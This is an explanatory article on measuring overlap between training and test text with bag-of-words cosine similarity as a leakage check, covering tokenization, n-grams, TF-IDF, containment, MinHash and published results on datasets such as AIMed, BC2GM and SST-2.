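# Bag-of-words cosine similarity as a check for leakage between training and test text

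## What leakage between training and test text is

In machine learning, leakage is information about test items that reaches a model through its training data and can raise its test score. In nearly every evaluation, developers split their examples into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they hold back until the fitting is over. For a classifier of film reviews, an example might be a sentence from a review with a label, positive or negative, that a person gave it. The test score is then the share of held-back sentences on which the model's output matches the person's label.

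People have already labelled the test sentences, so the model's score on them matters as an estimate of how it would do on reviews that no one has labelled. The estimate is good only to the extent that the test sentences can stand in for such reviews, and a test sentence that also appears in the training set with its label cannot. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other with prior access to the answer key.

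A quick way to look for leakage in text is to count the words in every training and test item and measure how similar each test item's counts are to each training item's, usually with cosine similarity. For word counts, this runs from 0, when two texts share no words, to 1, when they contain the same words in the same proportions. A test item that is very similar to a training item is worth examining more closely.

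Leakage includes errors that word counts cannot find. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts that arises from how someone collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. The relationship is absent from the population the researchers want to make claims about, so the model's score is usually too high. Their survey gathered reports of such errors from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. In one case, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it, an error that comparing training and test items would not expose.

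Two narrower terms apply to text. A near-duplicate is a copy of another text with small edits. Contamination is leakage in which a language model's training data contains items from a benchmark (a public test set on which many groups compare their models), or versions of those items. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of contamination. Much of the disagreement is about test questions that appear in training data without their answers. Palavalli and colleagues, in the proceedings of CONDA's *The First Data Contamination Workshop* (2024), count data as contamination only if it gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test item. This generally excludes questions without answers, though they grant that training on such questions will probably raise the score. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) includes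 these questions and calls them input contamination. The wider usage suits a check that works on text alone, because a match between two questions doesn't show whether the training data also contains the answer.

### How test text gets into training data

A common way to make a test set is to shuffle all the examples and set some aside. This works when the examples are independent. Sentences from the same document aren't independent because they share a topic, names, turns of phrase and sometimes whole clauses, and shuffling puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan report the same mistake in the study of diseased tissue, where researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients but had observations of the same patients in both sets.

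Copies cause the same problem more directly. People repost messages, sometimes with a word or two changed, and a random split can put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The same can happen when developers enlarge a small dataset by adding altered versions of its examples, a practice called augmentation, before splitting it. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) reports a random split of mental-health posts in which 13,164 of 26,228 test records were either augmented copies of training posts or originals whose augmented copies were in the training set.

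With large language models, test text can leak into training data without any dataset being split. Developers train these models on huge collections of web pages, and benchmarks are on the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* describes two ways this leakage happens. Some benchmarks are made from text already on the web, such as IMDB film reviews, and others are put online after they are made, for instance in a public code repository. The paper reports that 11.0% of the test sentences in SST-2, a benchmark of film-review sentiment, exactly match text in C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, apart from capitals and punctuation.

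Third parties then spread the items further. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index over 46 terabytes of web text and traced matching benchmark items to the pages that contained them. Some pages were the items' original sources. Others were online quizzes that had borrowed benchmark questions, or blogs and papers that quoted an item as an example. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds discussion forums and derivative datasets. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith.

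### Leakage through the input and through the labelled output

An example in a language dataset has an input text and an output, which is whatever a person marked as correct. Either can appear in both the training and test sets, and which of them matters depends on the task. Elangovan, He and Verspoor make this point in *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) before measuring overlap in several datasets.

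In classification, leakage happens when a test input is the same as a training input or nearly so. If the training set has "a dull, overlong thriller" labeled negative, and the test set has "a dull and overlong thriller", a model can reuse the training label. A shared label alone isn't evidence of leakage, since thousands of training sentences are labeled negative.

Entity recognition is the task of marking names in a text, such as gene names. The output is a piece of text, so it can leak even when the rest of the sentence does not. For example, a training sentence might report that BRCA1 repairs DNA, with BRCA1 marked as a gene, while a test sentence lists BRCA1 among risk factors for cancer. The sentences have almost nothing else in common, but a model that memorized the name in training can mark it in the test sentence without using the context.

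In relation extraction, a model decides whether two things named in a sentence stand in some relation, for example whether two proteins interact. Input leakage would occur if the same sentence were in both the training and test text, perhaps with a different pair of proteins marked each time. Leakage can also come from the participants, when the same two proteins occur together in quite different sentences in the training and test text. A model could then predict that they interact from their names alone, and comparing whole sentences would show little sign of this leakage.

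### Memorization and generalization

A model that only memorizes is a lookup table that returns the stored output for a text from the training set and nothing useful for any other text. A model generalizes when it produces correct output for texts that differ from those in training. Working models both memorize and generalize to some degree.

Memorizing can be useful. A gene recognizer that had stored every known gene name would be a good tool, and a question-answering system can rely on stored answers if its users keep asking the same few thousand questions. Elangovan and colleagues agree that memorizing is fine for models with enough varied training data. Leakage becomes a problem when people use the test score to judge how well a model handles new text. Suppose 30 of 100 test items have copies in the training set. A model that gets 95% of the copied items and 60% of the others right scores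 70.5%. A second model that gets 65% of both kinds right scores 65%. The first model scores higher but would do worse on new text.

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) gives the clearest early measurement of this problem in language tasks. It examines three popular benchmarks of short factual questions. All three were split at random and no question occurred twice word for word, so a search for exact duplicates would not have detected any leakage.

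Lewis and colleagues first compared answers, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. The training data contained the answer to 57.9% of test questions in WebQuestions, 63.6% in Natural Questions and 71.7% in TriviaQA. This overlap alone is weak evidence of a leak, because many questions have "David Bowie" or "India" as their answer, and TriviaQA accepts an average of nearly 14 versions of each answer, which makes a match more likely. Still, a model could get those questions right by choosing from a list of training answers.

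To find overlap between the questions themselves, they used human annotators, because they judged that automatic rules would produce both false positives and false negatives. For each of 1,000 test questions per benchmark, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that paraphrased the test question and had the same answer. They found at least one match for 27.5% of the test questions in WebQuestions, 32.5% in Natural Questions and 33.6% in TriviaQA. Of 100 overlapping pairs examined more closely, 81 differed by only one or two words, like "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Matching another 14 required some recognition of paraphrase, and the remaining 5 required a fuller understanding of the language.

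They then scored existing systems separately on the different kinds of question. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question paraphrased in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (reads retrieved Wikipedia pages) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B (answers without documents) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
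| BART (answers without documents) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The last row is a lookup method that involves no training. It finds the training question whose words best match those of the test question, giving rare words more weight, and returns that question's answer. It comes within five points of BART, so copying answers from the training set is enough to get most of BART's score on this benchmark. By the shares above, paraphrased questions account for roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points and about 23 of Fusion-in-Decoder's 51.4. The single score in the first column doesn't show how much of each system's score comes from paraphrased questions.

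Only part of the drop from left to right is due to leakage, though. Lewis and colleagues point out that frequent answers, such as countries and public figures, will be rarer among questions with no overlap. Those questions may simply be harder.

### Shared words, a revealed answer, a raised score

Overlap checks are easy to misread because "overlap" can mean several things: that the training and test texts share words, that test items derive from training items, that training items reveal the answers to test items, or that the model's score is higher than it would otherwise have been. Any of these can be true without the next. Cosine similarity between word counts is direct evidence only of shared words. It is computed from two lists of counts, which don't show where either text came from, and it doesn't use the model's output.

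Text can share many words with a test question without revealing its answer. Xu and colleagues called a benchmark question "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred somewhere in a collection of web text, then used a language model to sort the dirty questions by what the matching pages contained. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered collection, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, 2.1% with the answer in other words, and 10.9% without the answer. About 1% were coincidental matches, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which is both a benchmark question and a line in an unrelated dialogue. In an unfiltered web crawl from early 2025, 30.2% of the dirty questions appeared without the answer. Even long verbatim matches, which are a much stricter test than comparing word counts, therefore include a sizeable share of questions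 whose answers were not on the page. A paraphrase can also reveal an answer while sharing few words with the test question.

The presence of a test answer in the training text does not show that the model's score rose. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test items from a sentiment benchmark, then compared its results on those items and on test items they had left out. With 200 copies of the leaked data, accuracy was almost 40 points higher on the leaked items. In another run, the model could recall leaked labels, with a 15-point advantage when it had to fill in the label directly, but it gained less than one point on the task itself. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that repetition matters for newer models too. Scores on MATH, a benchmark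 of mathematics problems, rose with the number of copies of its test set in the training data, most sharply at around 100 copies.

Both experiments control what goes into training. Without that control, a gap between leaked and clean items can come from differences in difficulty, as it may in the results of Lewis and colleagues. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, also in the CONDA proceedings, showed this with addition. They trained a small language model on some sums and tested it on those sums and on new ones, in seven wordings. For numbers of certain lengths, the model did better on new sums in an easy wording than on leaked sums in a hard one.

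Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, removes the difficulty problem by testing every item with and without leakage. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. An arbitrary private record determined the right answer to each task, so a model without the record could only guess. For each combination of two language models and two programming languages, he trained two add-ons, gave each the records for a different half of the tasks, and compared the results on each task with and without its record. Exposure raised accuracy in every case, by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points. The larger model, Gemma 4 31B, gained more than three times as much as Mistral 7B on database queries, but Mistral gained more on Python tasks. The gains varied even though the leaked information was always of the same kind, so there is no fixed rate for converting an amount of leakage into points on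 a score.

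## How the similarity score is computed

Elangovan and colleagues measure the overlap between a training set and a test set by comparing the words in each test item with those in each training item. They keep the highest similarity for each test item, its best-match score, and average these scores over the test set. Any measure of text similarity could be used, but they use the cosine between counts of unigrams, bigrams or trigrams (runs of one, two or three words), ignoring stop words (common words such as "the" and "of").

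### A worked example

Take a training sentence, "The train left the station late", and a test sentence, "The late train left". A program splits each into words, puts them in lowercase and counts them:

| | the | train | left | station | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a bag-of-words vector. In a real dataset the rows have a column for every word in the collection, and nearly all the entries are 0. The cosine similarity of two such vectors *a* and *b* is

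cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / ( √(a₁² + a₂² + … ) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … ) )

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two counts in each column and adding up the results. This gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 5. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, which are √(4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = √8 for the training sentence and √4 = 2 for the test sentence. The similarity is 5/(√8 × 2), or about 0.88.

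Dividing by the vectors' lengths corrects for differences in text length. As Stanford NLP's online textbook on information retrieval explains, two documents that use words in the same proportions can still have very different vectors if one is much longer. The cosine similarity between a text and the same text pasted twice in a row is 1.

### Tokens, capitals and stop words

The program counts units called tokens. These are usually words, but the program also needs a rule for punctuation, numbers and symbols, and that rule can change the score. Elangovan and colleagues show a pair in which the training text is "E2F family members" and the test text is "E2F family members (1-5)". They report a unigram similarity of 100%, which is possible only if their program discarded the digits. If it had kept "1" and "5" as tokens, the similarity would have been 3/√15, or about 77%.

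Lowercasing and dropping punctuation help find copies, because people often reformat text when they reuse it. *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) reduces every document to a standard sequence of tokens before comparing them, so that texts which differ only in capitals, punctuation or formatting become identical. These steps also remove some real differences, such as that between "Polish" and "polish".

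Mathematical text loses more information when a tokenizer drops symbols. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for an AI agent with 12 groups of benchmark items. Their main tokenizer lowercases the text and keeps only runs of letters, digits and underscores, so "x + 3 = 7" and "x − 3 = 7" produce the same tokens. They therefore also searched mathematical text with a tokenizer that keeps the operators.

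Stop words raise the scores of unrelated texts, since almost any two English sentences share a few. "The price of the house rose" and "The colour of the sky changed" have a cosine of 5/8, or 0.63, when every word is counted. Without "the" and "of", it is 0. In the train example, where the sentences share their content, deleting "the" barely changes the similarity, which becomes 3/√12, or 0.87.

That is a good reason to delete stop words when counting unigrams. However, many stop lists include "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Some short texts, such as "What is it about?", may also contain only stop words, so deleting them leaves no tokens to compare.

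### Counts, presence and rare words

A simpler vector has a 1 for every word that occurs, however often, and a 0 for every other word. On the train sentences this gives 4/(√5 × 2), or 0.89, instead of 0.88. The choice matters more in long texts, where a single repeated word can dominate the result. A word that occurs ten times adds 100 to the sum of squares under the root, as much as 100 words that occur once each. But counts distinguish a page about a protein from one that mentions it once.

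A common compromise between plain counts and presence is to replace the count with one plus its logarithm. With natural logarithms, ten occurrences weigh 3.3 instead of 10. Zou and colleagues use a similar logarithmic count. Few content words repeat within a single sentence, so for single sentences plain counts and presence give nearly the same result, and more elaborate weighting adds little.

Counts and presence both ignore how common a word is in other texts, but two texts that share "phosphorylated" are more likely to have a common source than two that share "results". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) accounts for this by multiplying a word's count in a text by a weight that is larger when fewer documents contain the word. In lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, the weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number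 that contain the word. A word found in every document gets a weight of 0, so TF-IDF reduces the need for a handwritten stop list. Stanford NLP's *Tf-idf weighting* (2008) notes that the result is highest for a word that occurs many times within a small number of documents.

Suppose the two sentences about the train belong to a collection of 1,000 sentences. "The" occurs in all of them, "left" and "late" in 100 each, and "train" and "station" in 10 each. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 0 for "the", 1 for "left" and "late", and 2 for "train" and "station". The dot product is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, the vector lengths are √10 and √6, and the similarity is 0.77. It is lower than before because "station", the one word the sentences do not share, is now among the heaviest. If "station" were common and "train" rare, the similarity would go up.

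The drawback of TF-IDF weighting is that the score depends on the collection used to compute the weights as well as on the two texts. The same pair can score differently in different datasets, which makes TF-IDF scores hard to compare across studies. Anyone reporting them should name the collection, as Zou and colleagues do. They compute the weights separately for each benchmark, from the training tasks and that benchmark's items together. They also smooth the weights, which usually means adding a small constant to the document counts. With plain word counts, by contrast, a reader can check any score by hand.

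### Choosing the length of the n-grams

Unigram counts ignore word order, so any rearrangement of a sentence has a similarity of 1 to the original. Bigram counts preserve some of the order. The training sentence has five bigrams ("the train", "train left", "left the", "the station" and "station late"), and the test sentence has three ("the late", "late train" and "train left"). They share only "train left", so their similarity is 1/(√5 × √3) = 1/√15, or 0.26, compared with 0.88 for unigrams. The two sentences share no trigrams.

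Bigrams do not fully determine word order. In Broder's example, the sequences a, c, a, b, a and a, b, a, c, a contain exactly the same bigrams. Longer n-grams are stricter, but small edits lower their scores more, because changing one word alters every n-gram that includes it. For example, if a ten-word sentence has no repeated words, replacing a word near the middle gives a version whose similarity to the original is 9/10 with unigrams, 7/9 (0.78) with bigrams and 5/8 (0.63) with trigrams. An obvious near-duplicate can therefore have a low trigram score.

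Longer n-grams produce fewer coincidental matches. In *Koala*, Vu, He and colleagues (2023) built a searchable index of text used to train language models. In one collection of web text in the index, "in the ocean" occurs 44,233 times, "floating in the ocean" 580 times, and "plastic bags floating in the ocean" four times. The last phrase is a correct answer in a science benchmark, and only a match on all or nearly all of it would suggest that the collection contains the benchmark item or its source.

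When n is above 1, the score can depend on whether stop words are removed before or after the n-grams are formed. Removing them first creates bigrams from words that were not adjacent in the original text. Without "the", the training sentence yields "left station", and the bigram similarity of the two sentences about the train rises from 0.26 to 1/√6, or 0.41. Elangovan and colleagues say that they ignored stop words, but not whether they did so before or after forming the n-grams. Two people following their description could therefore get different bigram scores from the same data.

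A text must also have at least n tokens to be compared by its n-grams. A text of m tokens contains m − n + 1 n-grams, so a two-word review such as "good movie" has one bigram and no trigrams. Its trigram vector is all zeros, so its length is 0 and the cosine formula would divide by 0. Programs usually return a similarity of 0 in such cases, so the item appears to have no match even if the training set contains an exact copy. For gene names, which average fewer than three tokens, Elangovan and colleagues compared only unigrams.

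For short texts, unigrams without stop words are a reasonable first pass, and bigrams can help to sort the high-scoring pairs. Trigrams suit longer passages. In every case, reporting how many test items had no vector is useful, because these items lower the average score even though they were never checked.

### From pairs of texts to a whole test set

The rest of the procedure is a search for the maximum, followed by an average:

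```
Compare(test set, training set):
    total = 0
    for each test item t:
        total = total + BestMatch(t, training set)
    return total / number of test items

BestMatch(t, training set):
    best = 0
    for each training item r:
        s = Similarity(t, r)
        if s > best:
            best = s
    return best
```

This follows the algorithm of Elangovan and colleagues with one correction. Their printed version has "if score > bestscore" in place of the comparison with s, but it never assigns a value to "score". The conference version has the same error. Code copied literally would either stop with an error or, if "score" already existed with a value of 0, return 0 for every test item.

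Taking the maximum makes sense because a single copy in the training set is enough for a leak. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, use a similar design but average the similarities of the five closest training items. They also use embeddings, which are vectors produced by a trained model, instead of word counts. Averaging is a better measure of how densely the training set covers the area around a test item, but it is a poor way to find copies. A test item with one exact copy and four other neighbours at 0.3 would score only 0.44.

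The maximum similarity can only rise as the training set grows, because more training items mean more chances of a close match, whether or not anything has leaked. With general-purpose embeddings, all eleven of Kambhatla and colleagues' datasets had a higher average score against the full training set than against a random 1,000 training items. For Natural Questions, the average was 0.72 against the full set and 0.48 against the sample. Comparing two datasets' overlap scores is therefore risky unless their training sets are similar in size or the larger one is sampled down.

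The final average is the weakest part of the procedure because it can hide a few very high scores. If ten of 100 test items have exact copies in the training set, and so score 1, and the other 90 have best-match scores of 0.2, the mean is 0.28. The mean is also 0.28 if every item scores 0.28 and there are no copies. Elangovan and colleagues' figures for BC2GM, a set of biomedical sentences with gene names marked, show the same problem. The mean best-match score is 0.33 and the middle half of the sentences score between 0.27 and 0.38, but 47 of the 5,000 score 0.75 or more, and 41 of those score exactly 1.

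Zou and colleagues instead report the single highest similarity for each benchmark. The largest across all 12 groups is 0.083. The maximum will be high if the test set contains even one copy that the measure can detect, but it does not show how many there are. Once the best-match scores exist, listing how many test items score above several values, or plotting a histogram, requires no further similarity calculations. The mean is still useful for comparing two ways of splitting the same dataset.

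### Texts of different lengths

Although the cosine corrects for length when two texts use words in the same proportions, it does not do so when one text is only a part of the other. Suppose a short text has k words, a long text has m words, no word occurs twice in either, and every word of the short text also occurs in the long one. The dot product is k, because each shared word contributes 1. The lengths of the vectors are √k and √m. The similarity is therefore

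k / (√k × √m) = √(k/m)

For the train sentences without "the", k is 3 and m is 4, so the similarity is √(3/4), or 0.87. Two texts of these lengths cannot share more than k words, so √(k/m) is also the highest similarity they can reach if neither repeats a word. A 50-word question quoted in full inside a 1,000-word page has a similarity of only √(50/1,000), or 0.22, to that page, so a cut-off of 0.8 would miss every such question.

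Broder's containment addresses this. The containment of text A in text B is the number of distinct n-grams that occur in both, divided by the number of distinct n-grams in A. The quoted question has a containment of 1 in the page, while the page has a containment of 0.05 in the question. Containment therefore depends on the direction, unlike the cosine, which is the same whichever text comes first. For a leakage check, the useful value is the containment of the test item in the training text.

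Containment has the opposite weakness. A long enough page contains most of the everyday words in a short question by chance, so containment on unigrams flags far too much. It works better with longer n-grams. Alternatively, one can keep the cosine and split long training documents into passages about as long as the test items. Without either remedy, low similarities between short questions and long training texts are weak evidence that the questions have not leaked. Zou and colleagues also search for any run of 13 or 14 tokens that a training task shares with a benchmark item, which can find a question pasted into a longer text. They found no shared runs.

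### Jaccard similarity

Many checks use Jaccard similarity, which Broder calls resemblance. It is the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. The train sentences share four of five distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.8. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge list two shortcomings of the measure: it ignores how often a word occurs, and it ignores that some words are more informative than others. Broder accounts for how often n-grams occur by numbering the repeated ones, so that the second "rose" in a text differs from the first. "A rose is a rose is a rose" and "a rose is a flower which is a rose" have a Jaccard similarity of 60% on distinct words and 70% on numbered ones. He adds that leaving the numbers out seems faster in practice.

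For texts without repeated words, a formula links Jaccard similarity to the cosine. Suppose that both texts have k words and share s of them. The cosine c is s/k. The number of words in either text is 2k − s, so the Jaccard similarity J is s/(2k − s). Replacing s with ck gives J = c/(2 − c), and solving for c gives

c = 2J / (1 + J)

A Jaccard similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.67, and 0.8 corresponds to 0.89. If the texts differ in length, the cosine is somewhat higher than the formula gives. For example, the train sentences have five and four distinct words, and the cosine between those two sets of words is 0.894, while the formula gives 0.889. A cut-off for one measure therefore cannot be reused for the other. A Jaccard similarity of 0.85 indicates a closer match than a cosine of 0.85.

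### Avoiding a comparison of every pair

The algorithm compares every test item with every training item. Zou and colleagues compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, which makes about five million pairs, few enough for an ordinary computer to handle. With 1,000 test items and 30 million web documents, there are 30 billion pairs, and the documents are longer.

An inverted index avoids most of this work without changing the result. For each word, it lists the training texts that contain the word and how often. To score "The late train left", a program looks up the lists for its four words. For each text in a list, it multiplies the word's count in that text by its count in the test item and adds the product to the text's running total. It then divides the totals by the vector lengths. The program skips training texts that share no words with the test item, which would score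 0 anyway. Most of the remaining work comes from common words, because the list for "the" includes nearly every text, and this is another reason to delete stop words. The lists for bigrams are much shorter.

MinHash replaces each text with a short summary, called a sketch, which makes the answer approximate. Broder developed the idea for a collection of over 30 million web documents, where comparing all pairs would have taken about 450 trillion comparisons. Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling* describes a version in which a program converts every n-gram in a text into a number, uses a random rule to map each number to a new one, and keeps only the smallest result. It does this with 200 different rules, which are the same for all texts, and the 200 numbers it keeps form the text's sketch.

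The chance that two texts have the same smallest number under a random rule equals their Jaccard similarity. Each n-gram that occurs in either text is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the two minimums agree exactly when that n-gram occurs in both texts. For the distinct words of the train sentences, the minimums differ only when "station" gets the smallest number, which happens one time in five. They agree four times in five, which matches the Jaccard similarity of 0.8. The share of the 200 numbers on which two sketches agree is therefore an estimate of the Jaccard similarity, with a standard error of about 0.03 when the true value is 0.8.

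Broder's original method keeps several of the smallest numbers under one rule instead of one number under each of several rules. He considers a sample of 100 reasonable and 200 more than enough, which makes a sketch of 300 to 800 bytes. Comparing all pairs of sketches would still take too long for a large collection. To avoid this, Stanford NLP describes sorting the sketch numbers and considering only pairs of texts that share at least one number.

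Locality-sensitive hashing is a stricter filter. It usually divides each sketch into groups of numbers and passes only pairs that match on every number in at least one group. With 100 numbers in 20 groups of five, a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 has a 99.96% chance of passing, and a pair at 0.3 has about a 5% chance. Vu and colleagues used it to remove duplicates before building their index, with 100 numbers per document and single words as the n-grams.

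MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity, not cosine, so it is sensible to use it to find candidate pairs and then compute exact cosines only for those. This works when the texts are of similar length but fails for a 50-word question inside a 1,000-word page, because their Jaccard similarity is 0.05 and the pair would rarely become a candidate. Broder shows that estimating containment requires a sketch that grows with the document. He says that his method for limiting the size of such sketches is error-prone when a very short document sits inside a much longer one.

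For short test items and long training documents, it is better to search for the item's n-grams directly. Vu and colleagues do this with a compressed suffix array, which is based on a list of every position in a text, sorted by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can find and count them without reading the whole text. Building the index for 14 gigabytes of deduplicated Wikipedia text took 160 minutes on one processor core. The index returns exact phrase counts, so it is well suited to computing containment, whereas the cosine needs separate word counts for each document.

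## What the score showed on five language datasets

In 2021, Elangovan and colleagues computed the score for five datasets and checked whether models did better where the overlap was higher. Four of the datasets contain scientific or technical text, and the fifth is SST-2, the film-review benchmark.

| Dataset | Text | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AIMed | Sentences from biomedical abstracts | Decide whether two marked proteins interact |
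| BC2GM | Biomedical sentences | Mark the gene names |
| ChEMU | Passages from chemical patents | Mark compounds and details of reactions |
| BC3ACT | Biomedical abstracts | Decide whether an abstract is about protein interactions |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Decide whether the sentiment is positive or negative |

Their main model for the biomedical text was BioBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on biomedical papers. Most of their results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For AIMed, precision is the share of pairs the model marks as interacting that do interact, and recall is the share of interacting pairs that the model finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

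### Splitting AIMed by document

The strongest result comes from AIMed, where each item is a pair of protein names within a sentence. A sentence with three names yields three items, and one with five yields ten. Items from the same sentence differ only in which two names are marked. *Multiple kernels learning-based biological entity relationship extraction method* reports that AIMed has 5,834 pairs from 1,955 sentences in 225 texts, or about three pairs per sentence.

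Researchers usually test models on AIMed by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the items into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. If they shuffle the pairs before dividing them, most test pairs will have a near-duplicate in the training set. For example, if a test pair comes from a sentence with three names, each of the other two pairs from that sentence has a 90% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one is there is about 99%.

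With a random split, Elangovan and colleagues found an average unigram similarity of 96.95% between training and test text. When they kept all the pairs from a document on the same side of the split, the average was 67.14%. BioBERT's F1 fell from 77.9 to 64.4, and two other models lost similar amounts.

Airola, Pyysalo and colleagues (2008), in *All-paths graph kernel for protein-protein interaction extraction*, had already explained how a model can exploit the random split. Suppose a sentence names proteins P1 and P2 together and describes their relation to P3. The pairs P1–P3 and P2–P3 have almost the same context and usually the same label, so a model trained on one pair can reuse its label when tested on the other, which doesn't help it on a new document. The paper calls the random split of pairs invalid and cites an earlier finding that it can overstate F1 on AIMed by up to 18 points.

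The drop of 13.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. In Airola and colleagues' tests on AIMed, which they split by document, F1 had a standard deviation of 5.0 points across the ten parts, so the average had a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. BioBERT's results would have to vary far more than theirs for an unlucky split to produce a drop this large.

Although comparisons between papers are rough, the random split would also make the improvement on AIMed since 2008 look much larger than the document split does. The best F1 with document-level splits in Airola and colleagues' 2008 comparison is 63.5. BioBERT, which appeared in 2019, scores about one point higher than that on the document split and 14 points higher on the random one. The comparisons are rough because research groups prepare AIMed differently. One system with a published F1 of 59.0 scored 52.4 when Airola and colleagues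 ran it on their version of the data.

*Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (Wesley, 2026) reports even larger drops for small classifiers on a similar task, deciding whether a newspaper text places a person at a location. The English data had 307 person–place pairs from 35 documents. The measure was the share of items classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes, so guessing scores about 0.33 on the three-class task. On that task, a classifier built from many decision trees scored 0.730 with pairs split at random and 0.363 with pairs split by document, losing nearly all of its advantage over guessing. Logistic regression, a simpler method, fell from 0.542 to 0.395.

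These classifiers used only 15 features, such as the distance between the two names, and not the words of the text, but they could still pick up patterns specific to a document. Wesley also attributes the gap to names that recur in different documents, but splitting by document doesn't keep those names from appearing in both the training and test sets. A better explanation is that pairs from the same document appeared in both sets.

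### Scoring test items in groups

The other four datasets came with fixed test sets. Elangovan and colleagues stratified these, meaning they grouped the test items by best-match unigram similarity and scored the model separately on each group. They formed the groups once with fixed boundaries at similarities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and once by sorting the items by similarity and dividing the list into quarters.

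Fixed similarity intervals mean the same thing in every dataset, but some may hold very few items. In BC2GM, for example, only 47 sentences have a similarity of 0.75 or above. Quarters are large enough to give steadier scores, but their boundaries depend on the dataset. The most similar quarter of BC2GM starts at a similarity of 0.38, so most of its sentences are clearly not copies.

With fixed intervals, the scores mostly rose with similarity. From the least similar group to the most similar, F1 on ChEMU rose from 85.6 to 96.7 and accuracy on SST-2 rose from 85.0 to 96.8. On BC2GM, F1 rose from 74.5 to 87.1, then fell in the most similar group.

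The SST-2 result is weaker than it looks. Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, a page on a site that hosts datasets, lists 67,349 training items, 872 validation items and 1,821 test items. The percentages that Elangovan and colleagues report fit the test set of 1,821, and from them one can work out the number of sentences behind each score:

| SST-2 group | Sentences | Errors | Accuracy |
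|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity below 0.25 | 20 | 3 | 85.0% |
| Similarity of 0.75 or more | 63 | 2 | 96.8% |

The difference of almost 12 points comes from five errors in 83 sentences. If the errors had fallen at random, three or more would have landed among the 20 least similar sentences about 9% of the time. With two fewer errors in that group, its accuracy would have been 95.0% and the gap would have nearly disappeared.

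The closest matches could have raised the overall score only slightly, because there were few of them. The 63 most similar sentences make up 3.5% of the test set. If the model had done no better on them than on the least similar ones, its overall accuracy would have been about 0.4 points lower. Sentences in the middle groups may also have benefited from similar training items, but a large gap between the most and least similar groups does not imply a large error in the overall score. On AIMed, by contrast, nearly every test item had a close match under the random split.

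### Where higher similarity did not help

If close matches always helped, the model would do best on the most similar items. In three of the four datasets, it did worse on the most similar items than on less similar ones in at least one of the results.

On BC2GM, F1 fell from 87.1 to 78.5 in the most similar group. The loss was in recall, because the model missed gene names in exact copies of labelled training sentences, which have a similarity of 1. Annotators may have marked the two copies differently, in which case a model that had memorized the training labels would lose points for repeating them. The model may also not have memorized those sentences. The group is tiny, and some of its sentences are copyright lines with no gene names, so a few missed names can change the score a lot.

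On BC3ACT, F1 rose with similarity while accuracy fell from 85.8 to 77.5. A suggested cause is class balance, meaning the proportion of positive items in each group. To see how this could work, imagine a classifier that gets 80% of positive items and 90% of negative items right, whatever their similarity:

| Positive items out of 100 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 59 |
| 40 | 86% | 82 |

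The classifier is equally good in both rows. Accuracy falls because more of the items belong to the class it labels less accurately. F1 rises because there are fewer negative items to mislabel as positive and more positive items to label correctly.

Airola and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. Predicting that every pair of proteins interacts gives an F1 of 30.1 on AIMed, where about 17% of pairs do interact, and 70.3 on LLL, a small dataset where half of them do. They recommend also reporting AUC, which does not depend on class balance. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Their system's F1 ranged from 56.4 to 76.8 across five datasets, while its AUC stayed between about 80 and 85.

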